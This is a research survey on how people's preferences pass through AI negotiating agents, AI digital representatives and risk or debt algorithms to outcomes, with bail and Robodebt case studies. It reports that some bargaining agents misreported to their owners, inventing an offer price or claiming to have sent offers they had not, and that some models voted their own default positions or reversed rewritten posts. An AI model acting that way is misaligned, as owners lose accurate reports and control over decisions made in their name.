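*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports a large competition in which 278 participants wrote prompts for agents, which then held 180,098 negotiations. A language model scored the prompts for warmth and for dominance, meaning how firmly they told the agent to push its own interests. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but they failed to reach one more often. Warm agents reached more deals on somewhat worse terms. These results suggest that a tough instruction improves the terms of a deal but lowers the chance of reaching one. The two effects can cancel out, and the total depends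 on how much the owner loses when there is no deal.

The Project Deal data don't support this explanation. Items from aggressive sellers were 5.2 percentage points *more* likely to sell, with an interval from about −8 to 18. Vaccaro and colleagues did not randomise the style of the prompts, and people who wrote warm prompts may also have written clearer ones.

The percentages that experiments report also depend on what the researchers chose to vary. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations in which AI agents for a buyer and a seller agreed on a quantity of goods and a payment. They varied the models and, in the prompts, the stated cost of waiting for a deal. Among these factors, the cost of waiting accounted for 90% of the variation in how the two sides divided the gains. If that cost had differed only slightly between prompts, its share would have been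 smaller and the models' share larger, even with the same agents. Two other experiments also each found that the factor they varied most made a difference. Project Deal compared a company's strongest model with its smallest, and the car experiment compared hundreds of authors who had written their prompts from scratch.

Liang and Xu's results also show that an owner can't predict how a model will divide a deal from its general capability alone. When they replaced a buyer's GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini and left the seller unchanged, the buyer's share of the gains fell from 37.9% to 35.2%. But the most capable model from Alibaba's Qwen family was the worst seller in negotiations with other companies' top models, and kept only 27% of the gains.

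### Whose influence each experiment measures

Project Deal identifies the AI's own influence by changing the model while keeping the owners the same. *Agentic Interactions* identifies the influence of the person who wrote the instructions by changing the author while keeping the model and the goal the same. Neither estimates the effect of a change in what an owner wants. The closest figure is the $6 difference that accompanied $26 higher asking prices in Project Deal, though differences between the goods may explain much of it.

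In both experiments, all of the owner's influence on the bargaining goes through the AI because the owner takes no part in it. The AI-routed share is therefore 100% by design. It would be the same if an agent picked up only a little of what its owner wanted, so it doesn't measure how well the agent represents its owner. In Project Deal, one agent correctly inferred its owner's tastes from an interview but bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. He would have mentioned that snowboard immediately if the agent had asked.

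*Choose Your Agent* (2026) describes designs like the car experiment and the prompt competition as ones in which people customise an agent that then negotiates autonomously. An AI that only gives advice leaves the decisions to its owner. A delegate that consults its owner along the way falls between these two arrangements.

Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested AI agents that bargain for an owner in 11,200 runs of seven bargaining games with eight models. In one condition, the agent got a written description of what its owner wanted and then bargained alone. In another, it had to ask the owner what they wanted, could return with questions at any time, and needed the owner's consent to close a deal. A language model played the owner, so the results show how an extra source of guidance affects an agent, and real people might behave differently.

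Agents with an owner to consult earned 13.7% more on average. The gain disappeared when the owner answered only with phrases like "I'll leave it to you". When the owner took part fully in the opening conversation and then became passive, the gain was 7.0%, about half as large. So the agents benefited from what the owners told them, and about half of that benefit came after the point at which Project Deal and the car experiment stopped taking input from owners. Owners made the most difference in simple bargaining over a price, and no statistically significant difference in two games where the parties divided several kinds of goods.

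Agents with an owner also made more extreme opening offers on average, and opening offers were strongly correlated with payouts. This fits the idea that owners affect prices mainly by telling their agents what to ask for. But the researchers did not randomise opening offers, which is the same weakness that asking prices had in Project Deal.

Consultation lets the owner accept or refuse a deal, but the owner does not see the negotiation and knows only what the agent tells them. In 14.3% of games, agents treated their owners badly, for example by leaving out an important alternative or claiming to have sent an offer that they had not sent. One agent told its owner that the other side was offering $52 when the offer was $48. An owner who believed that report would be agreeing to a price that nobody had offered. The owner's consent is a mixed route, so an error like this can affect it.

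## AI representatives in group decisions

An AI that stands in for one member of a group has to represent that person's view in a decision that also depends on everyone else. Researchers call such an agent a *digital representative*. In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) proposes giving every citizen a digital representative that would read each bill and vote as the citizen would. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) applies the same idea to company votes.

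### The AI that combines opinions

An AI can also take a place later on the path, where it turns many opinions into one group position. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built such a mediator and called it the Habermas Machine, after the theorist Jürgen Habermas. They tested it in the UK on groups of about five people, with questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A discussion runs as follows:

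1. Each member privately writes an opinion.
2. One language model drafts many group statements. Another predicts how each member would rank them, and the system selects statements by combining the predicted rankings.
3. The members rank the selected statements themselves.
4. Each member writes a critique of the winner. The system drafts revised statements, and the members rank those.

Members preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement rose by about eight percentage points in groups that used the AI, but did not change in groups whose members only read one another's opinions.

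Tessler and colleagues also estimated how much weight the statements gave to dissenters. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement and 0.36 in the one revised after critiques. In a group of five, that is about 0.20 per dissenter at first and 0.25 after revision. These weights come from comparing different groups, so they don't measure how far a statement would have moved if one member had changed their mind.

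In this process, people's written opinions reach the statement through the AI mediator, while their rankings affect it directly. A digital representative adds a second AI between the person and the mediator.

### Representation as an equivalent outcome

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) ask what makes such a representative good. In their formal setting, each participant i has preferences θ_i and a behaviour π_i, which gives the probability of each thing the participant might write at each stage. A *decision mechanism* τ, such as the AI mediator, turns what the participants write into the next stage. The last stage is the outcome ω, which gives each participant a payoff g_i(ω, θ_i).

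One possible standard is that the representative must write any given text with the same probability as the person would. Jarrett and colleagues consider this too strict, because two critiques that differ only in style may lead to the same result. Checking only that single replies match is too weak, because small errors can compound over several stages.

They therefore judge a representative by the outcome. Let π\* be the participants' real behaviour and π̃ their behaviour with one or more representatives substituted. The distance between the two is

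max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(ω)] under π\*, E[Q(ω)] under π̃ ),

where Q is a way of scoring outcomes and L measures the difference between the scores. A distance of zero is *outcome equivalence*. Because of the maximum, the representative has to do well under every mechanism and every scoring method in the chosen set.

Jarrett and colleagues prove that every exact copy of a person meets this standard, and that other representatives also meet it if the mechanisms ignore some features of what people write. This is sensible when the ignored feature is style. But if the mechanisms ignore a participant altogether, anything meets the standard for representing that participant.

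### Replacing people's critiques

Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on records of 1,662 discussions with the AI mediator, involving 2,290 people. The representatives wrote only the critiques, after the mediator had written its draft using opinions the participants had written themselves.

The researchers fine-tuned two language models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, to maximize the probability of the critiques that participants had written. The models received the question, the participant's opinion, the draft statement, and the same person's opinions and critiques on other questions. Models that received only demographic details in place of the material from other questions did much worse. The researchers ran the final tests on 462 participants whose discussions they had kept out of the training data.

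Jarrett and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models with untuned ones of the same size and with the real critiques. Another model predicted how much participants would agree with the revised statement. Predicted agreement fell significantly with the untuned models, but little or not at all with the fine-tuned ones, whether they replaced one member or the whole group. No participants rated the new statements. Jarrett and colleagues recommend their representatives for simulations, not as substitutes for accountable people.

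A large language model also compared the new statements with those based on the real critiques. When a representative replaced only one person, even the smaller untuned model came within 13% of the highest possible score. The gap grew to 30% when the model replaced everyone. Jarrett and colleagues attribute the small gap in the single-person case to the mediator, which they saw disregard outlying critiques. A bad representative can score well when it replaces one person, because a single critique has little effect whether the person or the representative writes it.

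That observation is hard to reconcile with the finding that critiques *increased* the minority's weight. Perhaps the mediator discarded the untuned models' critiques because they were odd in ways that real dissent isn't.

In one example from the experiment, a participant worried that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people out of the country. The larger fine-tuned model repeated this worry, while the smaller one wrote that it agreed with the draft, which "captures the nuances of the issue well". Many participants might have written something like that, so training a model to produce probable critiques can lead it to write the same for everyone.

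### High agreement without influence

Suppose 90% of people favour a proposal, and a representative always votes yes, whoever it represents. Its votes match its principals' views 90% of the time, but its vote stays the same when a principal changes their mind. The table compares it with two other hypothetical representatives.

| Representative | Agreement with principals | Rise in its chance of voting yes when a principal switches from no to yes |
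|---|---|---|
| always votes yes | 90% | 0 |
| votes correctly 85% of the time, whatever the principal's view | 85% | 0.70 |
| votes correctly for all supporters and half of opponents | 95% | 0.50 |

The least accurate of the three AI representatives responds most to its principal. The agreement score depends on how common each view is, so when one view is very common, errors about the others hardly affect it.

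The problem can be even harder to detect when only the group's outcomes are compared. Suppose five people decide by majority vote, and each independently favours the proposal with probability 0.9. If the representative that always votes yes replaces one of them, it votes differently from that person 10% of the time. This changes the result only if the other four are split two against two, which has a probability of 6 × 0.9² × 0.1² ≈ 0.049. The result therefore stays the same in 99.5% of decisions. If such representatives replace all five people, the result stays the same in 99.1% of decisions, but the proposal would pass even if all five people opposed it.

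### Changing one person's opinion

A better test compares two changes. Let Y_self(p) be the group's decision when a person with preference p speaks for themselves, and Y_rep(p) the decision when a representative speaks for them. The other members start with the same views each time and may respond to what they read. The two effects of a preference change are

- speaking for oneself: E[Y_self(1)] − E[Y_self(0)]
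- through the representative: E[Y_rep(1)] − E[Y_rep(0)]

Suppose a group divides a budget, and one member comes to want 20 percentage points more for privacy. If she argues for it herself, privacy gets four points more in the final budget. If her representative argues for it, privacy gets three points more, so the representative has passed on three quarters of her influence. Researchers should report both changes and their ratio.

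If a representative produces equivalent outcomes under *both* preferences, the two effects must be equal. Jarrett and colleagues' standard doesn't guarantee this because it takes each person's preferences as fixed, and their experiment averages over the opinions that participants happened to hold. A good representative has to meet their standard as well as produce equal effects, because equal effects alone don't guarantee equivalence. For example, a representative that always asks for ten points too much could respond perfectly to every change of mind and still misstate what its principal wants.

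If researchers applied the test to the critique experiment by giving the new opinion to both the mediator and the representative, the statement might change even if the representative wrote the same critique as before. To isolate the representative's influence, they would give the new opinion only to the representative and leave the mediator with the old one. The resulting change in the statement would be a path-specific effect.

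Researchers also need to allow for answers that vary by chance. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compared simulated people with real respondents who answered the same questions twice, ten days apart. The real respondents moved to the other side of the scale in 8.1% of cases. With the standard simulation methods, two independent answers from the same simulated person fell on different sides in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases. The paper's method lowered this to 7.4%. Without a comparison run in which the opinion stays the same, a researcher could mistake this variation for a response to a change in opinion. Replaying the simulation with fixed randomness removes the variation.

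Some outcomes can't respond to one member's change of mind. A vague statement that everyone accepts, for example, would probably stay the same whether or not that member had an AI representative. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) first had AI representatives write policy statements together in 1,000 simulated discussions. The simulated people were so easily satisfied that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. The researchers then switched to dividing a budget among four priorities, where more for one means less for another.

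The human half of the comparison is harder because people can't change their views on request and then change them back. Researchers could instead assign each participant a budget to defend, pay them according to how close the group's decision comes to it, and randomise whether they speak or brief a representative. This would measure how well a representative passes on an assigned goal, which may be easier to explain than a view the participant sincerely holds.

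### What studies of AI stand-ins have measured

No published study seems to have changed one real person's opinion and rerun a group decision with and without an AI representative, but several have measured parts of the path from a person's opinion to the group's decision.

After switching to budgets, Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 simulated discussions, randomising each representative's instructions and underlying model. They measured influence as the similarity between a simulated person's preferred budget and the final one, calculated as 100 minus half the sum of the absolute differences. Someone who wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 scores 80 if the group settles on four equal parts. The score alone doesn't measure influence, because someone who wanted equal parts would score 100 even if the group would have chosen them anyway.

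Because the researchers assigned the instructions at random, differences between instructions in how closely the budget matched the principals' wishes are causal effects. Representatives brought the budget closer to those wishes when they wrote longer messages, were less cooperative, spoke later or stated their preferences in numbers. Exaggerating those numbers helped less than stating them plainly. Claude Opus 5 did better than the other four models, and Mistral Large did worse. Two people with the same wishes could therefore have unequal influence because their representatives had different settings or came from different vendors. The researchers didn't vary the wishes themselves.

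A representative also has to recognize when its principal's wishes have changed. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether personal assistants can do this, using six months of generated conversation for each of 360 simulated users. In one example, a woman who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice. She mentions the new job but not the new preference. The models have to choose the most suitable of five replies, one of which matches the user's old preference.

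If errors were spread evenly, 25% of the wrong answers would match the old preference. All 25 models chose it more often than that, and the difference was significant for 23 of them. The best model answered 52.8% of all questions correctly. The researchers had kept only questions that five models got wrong without the conversation history, so accuracy in ordinary use may be higher. When they added one sentence stating the change, the accuracy of two of the newest models rose by 11 to 22 percentage points. The models seem to respond better to a stated preference change than to one they have to infer.

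In practice, people may not correct their AI representatives. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI representatives join discussions on their own, using a stored profile of each user. Users can correct what their representative wrote, but only 8 of 91 had done so. It isn't clear how many of the others had changed their minds or disagreed with what their representative wrote. Updating the profile affects only later contributions, so earlier ones stay in discussions that may still be open.

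Low and colleagues also found signs that representatives failed to convey users' own views. Within the same discussion, opinions that representatives wrote from stored profiles had a similarity score of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions based on an interview about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from profiles began with the same phrase. Longer profiles did not make opinions more distinctive. However, only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and users who sat for one may have had more unusual views.

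An AI representative's votes also depend on what developers ask it to do. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) created 100 fictional American voters and had four models vote for them on contested policies. When the models predicted how each voter would vote, the votes matched the model's own default position 57% to 65% of the time. When they instead judged what would serve the voter in the long run, the votes matched it 72% to 83% of the time. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%, which leaves little room for differences between voters to affect the votes. Each voter's views stayed the same, so the study compares different people rather than one person before and after a change of mind.

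Language models can reverse a person's position even when they are rewriting that person's own text. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), some rewritten posts changed from opposing a position to supporting it, or the reverse, disproportionately in the direction of the model's bias. For posts about acknowledging climate change, the reported reversal rates were as high as 57% for one model and 19% for another. If most people already lean the same way as the model, few posts are at risk of reversal, so the overall agreement rate can stay high.

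*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) changed the debate speeches but kept the simulated members of parliament the same. When the speeches argued the opposite case, votes from two Qwen models did not change, while a Llama model voted in favour less often. The Qwen models could have followed each member's known position despite the speeches, or ignored both. Changing the members' positions would distinguish between these explanations.

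Most other research on AI models of individuals, often called *digital twins*, checks them against people's answers at a single point in time. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a chapter based on work by Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, reports that fine-tuned models could predict citizens' choices between policy proposals better than party lines alone. This suggests that a model can represent more than the typical member of a group. In one part of *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), however, twins predicted fewer than 60% of individual choices correctly. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) argues that giving twins more personal information is not enough to fix such problems.

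Even an accurate digital twin may stop matching its human as that person's views change. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) found that twins' answers varied less than people's, and describes using twins to study change as harder to defend. Researchers could test this with panels that survey the same people for years, which *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) uses to build twins. They could build a twin from someone's early answers, add a later answer that shows a change of mind, and check whether the twin's other predictions change as that person's answers did.

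### Human representatives fail the test too

A defender of AI representatives can reply that no councillor would pass this test either, because if one of 10,000 residents changes her mind about buses, the councillor's vote will almost certainly stay the same. Delegating to someone you choose yourself can also make a group's decision less accurate. In simulations of participatory budgeting, *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) found that the accuracy of the outcome was 0.847 when some people abstained and 0.825 when all of them gave their votes to a personal delegate instead.

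A low score does not by itself disqualify a representative, because its value depends on how the person would otherwise take part. A representative that passes on half of a person's change of mind reduces the influence of someone who would have attended the meeting, but increases the influence of someone who would have stayed away, whose change of mind would otherwise have had no effect. In an experiment by Anthis and colleagues with 746 people, most preferred to speak for themselves, but they preferred having a representative to giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. These ratings don't measure how much influence people had.

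The comparison with councillors is weaker than it looks, however. A councillor has to weigh thousands of residents against one another, so she can't follow each of them. A personal AI representative acts for only one person and can be expected to follow that person's views. A councillor who ignores thousands of residents when they change their minds may also lose the next election, whereas a personal representative that misses such a change stays in place until the person it represents notices.

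Councillors differ in what they overlook, so some of their mistakes may cancel out, but a single model that represents everyone in a town may miss the same change of opinion for all of them at once. The test therefore needs a second version, in which researchers change many people's opinions in the same direction and compare how far the group's decision moves with and without the AI representatives.

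## Algorithms in bail and welfare decisions

Officials have to apply the rules that councils and parliaments make to thousands of people, and many agencies use software for part of that work. In American bail hearings, an algorithm gives a judge a recommendation and the judge decides. In Robodebt, an Australian welfare scheme, software took over most of the work staff had done to establish whether someone owed money. Both place an algorithm between what the public wants and what happens to a person, but a human official decides afterwards only in the bail hearings.

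These algorithms are much simpler than a language model. The bail tools add up points on a checklist, and the step that caused Robodebt's failure was a division. But their effects on real decisions are unusually well documented, and a preference can reach an outcome by the same routes as it would with a more sophisticated system.

### How a preference gets into a bail recommendation

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the person can go home before trial without paying or must first deposit money. People who can't pay may stay in jail for weeks. The main risks the judge has to weigh are that the person will miss a court date and that police will arrest them again.

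More than 40 American counties use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which calculates pretrial risks from a person's age and criminal history. It gives two scores from 1 to 6 and a warning flag for violence. A separate table turns the scores into a recommendation. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) explains that the scoring is the same everywhere but the table can differ between jurisdictions. Two counties could therefore give the same person the same scores but opposite recommendations.

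Local preferences affect the release recommendations through this table. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, written for places that adopt the PSA, recommends that a team of judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police, jail staff and others fill in each box with the level of release they would typically want. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) describes local courts, prosecutors and public defenders choosing the recommendations together. Residents can influence the table only through these officials.

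Kentucky's legislature made the choice itself through House Bill 463, which from June 2011 recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The state's checklist gave each person 0 to 24 points, with 0 to 5 counting as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. According to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), the legislature wanted to reduce the cost of the state's jail population.

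*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) shows how much of a policy choice the 14-point cutoff was. About 90% of cases fell below 14 points, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32% of cases. To match what judges were already doing, the legislature would have had to set the cutoff at 4 points, which would not have changed the algorithm's predictions.

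A change in public preference can thus affect the legislature, then the algorithm's recommendation, then the judge, and finally the arrested person. This is a mixed route. The same preference can also reach judges without the algorithm, because they read newspapers and, in many states, face elections.

### Kentucky's new recommendation

Before the law took effect, a court officer phoned the judge with the facts of a case and could mention the risk level. Afterwards, the officer had to mention the risk level and any recommendation. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

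Albright studied about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. The recommendations were not randomly assigned, so the study compares the change in decisions for low- and moderate-risk cases, which began to receive recommendations, with the change for high-risk cases, which did not. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31% in the low- and moderate-risk cases. High-risk cases had no similar rise, so a general shift towards leniency can't explain the result.

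But the law introduced both the recommendation and the duty to discuss the risk level at the same time. Albright separates their effects by comparing people just above and just below the cutoff. After the law, people who scored 13 were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail than people who scored 14. Before the law, when the two groups differed only in their label and background, the gap was 6.5 percentage points. The difference of 6.2 percentage points is a first estimate of what the recommendation added.

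It may still be too high, because some judges had not been using risk levels before the law. The line between low and moderate risk offers a check, since people on both sides of it got the same recommendation. The label alone made a difference of 7.9 points there before the law and 9.9 points afterwards, which suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 7.9/9.9 = 80% of cases. If R is the effect of the recommendation and L the effect of the label "moderate" instead of "high", then

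R = 6.2 − 0.2 × L.

Albright calculates that L lies between 0 and 8.1 percentage points, so R lies between 4.6 and 6.2. People who scored 14 points were released without money bail in 16% of cases, so R is an increase of roughly 30% to 40% over that rate. The range allows for uncertainty about the label but treats the other estimates as exact. The data from before the law cover less than three months, and the difference between 7.9 and 9.9 is not statistically significant, so the true range is wider.

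Judges heard the risk level but not the points, so they could learn which side of the cutoff a borderline case fell on only from the level. The jump at the cutoff must therefore have come through the algorithm's output. Some of the 15-point rise may have come another way, because a judge who had read the new law could have recognised a first-time shoplifter as low risk before the officer said anything.

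Albright finds a rise of about 15 points, from 66%, even in minor cases where the person had no risk factors and the label told the judge nothing new. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation shifted some of the blame for a release that went wrong from judges to the legislature. The same rise would occur if judges wanted to comply with the law or found it tiresome to give a reason. All three motives would pass on the legislature's choice, but only the reluctance to give a reason would have less effect if overriding became even easier.

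If judges had followed every recommendation, release without money bail would have risen by 69 points in the low- and moderate-risk cases, from 31% to 100%. It rose by 15 points, or 22% of that amount. The estimates also give a rough idea of how a small change in the legislature's preference would affect borderline cases. If the legislature had withdrawn the recommendation from people with 13 points but still called them moderate risk, between 46 and 62 more of every 1,000 such people would have faced money bail.

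The study begins with the law, so it doesn't identify how public opinion affected the legislature.

### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, started using the PSA in 2017 and agreed to test it at the same time. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the method. The commissioner (the official who holds first hearings in the county) received a printout only if the last digit of the case number was even. The printout gave the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history they were based on. A clerk assigned case numbers in sequence and prosecutors couldn't see them in advance, so which cases got a printout was effectively random.

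Among the first year's 1,891 cases, commissioners granted release without payment in 74.8% of those without the printout and 74.4% of those with it. This small average difference combines changes in opposite directions. The percentages below come from counts for the same cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

| Algorithm's recommendation | Cash bail without the printout | Cash bail with the printout | Change in percentage points |
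|---|---|---|---|
| release without payment | 14.9% | 11.4% | −3.4 |
| cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% | +8.3 |

Overall, agreement with the recommendation rose from 69.9% to 75.5%. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report the same pattern for the full trial in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, the printout lowered the rate of release without payment from 58% to 45%.

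The trial identifies the effect of giving a commissioner the printout. A change in local preferences would instead alter the table, and so the recommendation in some cases, while the scores and the criminal history stayed the same. The trial did not compare two recommendations for the same kind of case.

This effect might be small. The commissioner who heard most of the cases told Greiner and colleagues that he began with the score for missed court dates and the facts behind it, and paid less attention to the recommendation, the part of the printout that carried the county's preferences. A county could measure the effect directly by writing two tables, one stricter than the other, and choosing at random which one produces the recommendation in each case.

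Danser and colleagues found no significant change further along the path, in new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. They suggest that the scores may not have distinguished well between high and low risks, and that bail itself may have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave if released without payment but not if they had to post bail. If the printout changed the decision in one case in ten, and bail changed the behaviour of 5% of those people, the outcome would differ in only one case in 200.

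The county adopted the tool partly out of concern about racial disparities. The trial found no sign that using the tool in the courtroom affected those disparities. The trial did not evaluate other reforms the county made in the same period.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked whether the printout made decisions more accurate. They counted a decision as an error if it required cash from someone who would have behaved well without it, or released someone who would not. The first kind of error is hard to count because nobody sees how a person who had to pay would have behaved otherwise. Because cases were randomised, the share of people who would behave well is the same in both groups, so if one group contains more people who were released and behaved well, it must contain fewer who had to pay unnecessarily. The researchers could therefore compare the groups' error rates without knowing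 either rate, and they found no significant improvement.

This comparison assumes that the printout affects people's behaviour only through the decision about cash, which may not quite hold. The table also recommended a level of supervision, and closer supervision could affect behaviour even if the bail stayed the same. The hearings were also not blind. Greiner and colleagues observed that both lawyers got copies of the printout, and that the commissioner usually mentioned it when announcing the decision, with the arrested person in the room. The lawyers' copies don't violate the assumption if they affect behaviour only by changing the commissioner's decision about cash, but they mean that the commissioner's response to the algorithm includes the lawyers' responses.

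### When judges learn from the algorithm

A commissioner in Dane County saw the printout in about half of all cases, and what he learned from those cases could affect how he decided the others. Wang and Baiocchi show that this learning changes what such a trial measures. Their *global effect* compares decisions when decision-makers always have the algorithm with decisions when they never do. It is the sum of the immediate effect and the habituation effect. A government deciding whether to adopt a tool usually wants to know the global effect.

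Their simplest example is a decision-maker who comes to rely on the tool. The chance of agreeing with the algorithm is

q + b × Z + c × S × Z,

where q is the chance without any help and Z is 1 if the person sees the recommendation in this case and 0 otherwise. S is a running average of past exposure, from 0 for none to 1 for constant use. The immediate effect is b, and c shows how much it grows with experience. If the judge always sees the recommendation, S approaches 1 and the effect approaches b + c. In a trial that shows it in a random half of cases, S stays near 0.5 and the measured effect is only b + 0.5c.

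Dane County's 5.6 points could therefore fit several different effects of permanent use. If experience makes no difference, permanent use would also raise agreement by 5.6 points. If b is 1.6 and c is 8, it would raise agreement by 9.6 points. If the commissioner gradually stops reading the printouts, with b at 9.6 and c at −8, it would raise agreement by only 1.6 points. The averages for the two groups can't show which of these is right.

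The algorithm may also change decisions in cases without a printout. Wang and Baiocchi define a *skilling effect* as the difference between someone who has just lost the algorithm and someone who never had it. After seeing a thousand printouts, a commissioner may know that a pending charge raises the score and start to give it more weight in every case. The gap between cases with and without a printout then shrinks even though the algorithm has become more influential. An analyst would also misjudge the route of that influence, because the commissioner's decision in a case without a printout looks like unaided human judgement. Imai and colleagues tested for such spillover between cases and found none, but acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect it.

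Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising judges instead of cases. Some judges always have the algorithm, some never do, some start using it at different times, and some stop using it. With five time periods, this design needs at least ten judges, so it won't work in a county where one commissioner hears nearly every case. Kentucky's estimates come closer to the effect of permanent use, since every judge there was supposed to hear the recommendation in every eligible case for two years.

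When a new preference makes the table stricter, commissioners who have found the recommendations sensible for years may follow the table at first and then lose confidence in it. The new preference may therefore have a different effect in the first month than two years later, and researchers should state which effect they are estimating.

### Robodebt

Australian income support depends on how much a person earns each fortnight. The welfare agency, Centrelink, compared what people had declared with the yearly earnings employers reported to the tax office. For years, its staff investigated about 20,000 of the mismatches annually and could ask an employer for payslips before deciding that someone owed money.

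The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, describes the automated system that replaced manual checks from 2016. The system sent letters asking people to explain income mismatches online, and the number of cases rose to hundreds of thousands a year. If someone didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips from years earlier, the software spread their yearly earnings evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average. No member of staff had to look at the case or contact the employer first, so in practice people had to prove that they did not owe the money.

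A hypothetical example shows the error in the calculation. Suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman is out of work for 13 fortnights and correctly receives $500 in each. She then finds a job, stops claiming, and earns $1,500 in each of the other 13 fortnights. Her yearly earnings are $19,500, which averages $750 a fortnight. On that income, her benefit would have been $500 − 0.5 × $650 = $175. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of $325 for each of the 13 fortnights she claimed and bills her for $4,225, although she owes nothing.

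Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but people on income support often have irregular work. When the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

The correction took more than three years. Complaints and press reports multiplied at the end of 2016, and the agency improved its letters and website but kept averaging. From early 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that an average was not proof of a debt. Each ruling dealt with only one person's debt, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level. The government did not appeal these rulings or apply them to anyone else.

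In 2019, two women took the government to the Federal Court. The agency cancelled the first woman's debt, which left the court with little to decide. In September, the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government stopped relying on averaging in November. Eight days later, it conceded the case of the second woman, Deanna Amato, and the court declared her debt invalid. In May 2020, the government promised refunds.

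### Which routes the Robodebt record can separate

If a person's payslips have survived, investigators can measure almost exactly how averaging changed that person's debt. The software followed a fixed formula, so they can calculate the debt once from average earnings and once from the real fortnightly earnings, then take the difference. This difference is an example of the AI's own influence, because only the formula changes.

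The harm from removing staff is harder to estimate. Let D(average, no check) be the debt when the software averages and nobody checks, and D(average, check) the debt when an official investigates first. The record shows D(average, no check) for hundreds of thousands of people but not D(average, check) for the same people, and the cases that staff investigated in earlier years were a selected group.

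The two changes also interacted. An official who obtained the payslips wouldn't have needed the average, so averaging did most of its damage in cases where nobody looked for payslips. But human involvement alone didn't protect people, since staff applied averages by hand in the scheme's first year, before the online system. The Royal Commission considered the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm, which is plausible if it means the removal of people who would have investigated.

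A tribunal ruling could wipe out the debt of the person who appealed, but for more than two years such rulings had no apparent effect on the formula. People who never appealed might not have benefited as much from appealing, because those who did may have had better records or more help. The court cases led the government to seek the Solicitor-General's advice, so both were steps on the same path, and the credit for ending the scheme can't be divided between them using the timeline.

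The record has the least evidence on the influence of the public's preferences. Many voters probably wanted the government to recover overpaid benefits, and ministers presented the scheme as a way to do that. But with only one country and one scheme to study, nobody can tell what the government would have done if voters had cared less about overpayments.

### Exact execution and official discretion

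A defender of automation can argue that officials weaken the public's influence. Kentucky's elected legislature recommended release in nine cases out of ten, but the state's judges moved only 22% of the way towards that. Software would have followed the recommendation in every case, and would have responded just as fully if a later legislature had changed it. On the other side, automation might be expected to weaken the public's influence because people can't argue with a formula as they can with an official.

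The bail studies give this reply some support. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) examined reforms in Kentucky and Virginia and concluded that the effects of risk tools depend crucially on how judges use them. Discretion can also allow pressures unrelated to the case to affect decisions. Albright cites research by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang which found that judges become harsher after police arrest an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. The judges may be responding to public feeling, which would make this a form of human-routed influence, but the harsher treatment falls on someone who had no part in the crime.

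But Kentucky allowed judges to override the recommendation, so the 22% doesn't measure disobedience. Automatically releasing everyone below 14 points would have removed the discretion that the state gave judges. A legislature that lets officials depart from a rule may want them to consider facts that the rule omits.

Whether they do so well varies from place to place. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the algorithm in every case would have produced more errors than the commissioners made, for both missed court dates and violent crime. It would also have raised the share of people facing cash bail from 25% to 36%. In Kentucky, by contrast, full automation would have made decisions far more lenient. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a study of 62 judges in which some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they were better at picking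 out what mattered in the additional information they had. The same discretion led the other judges to make worse decisions.

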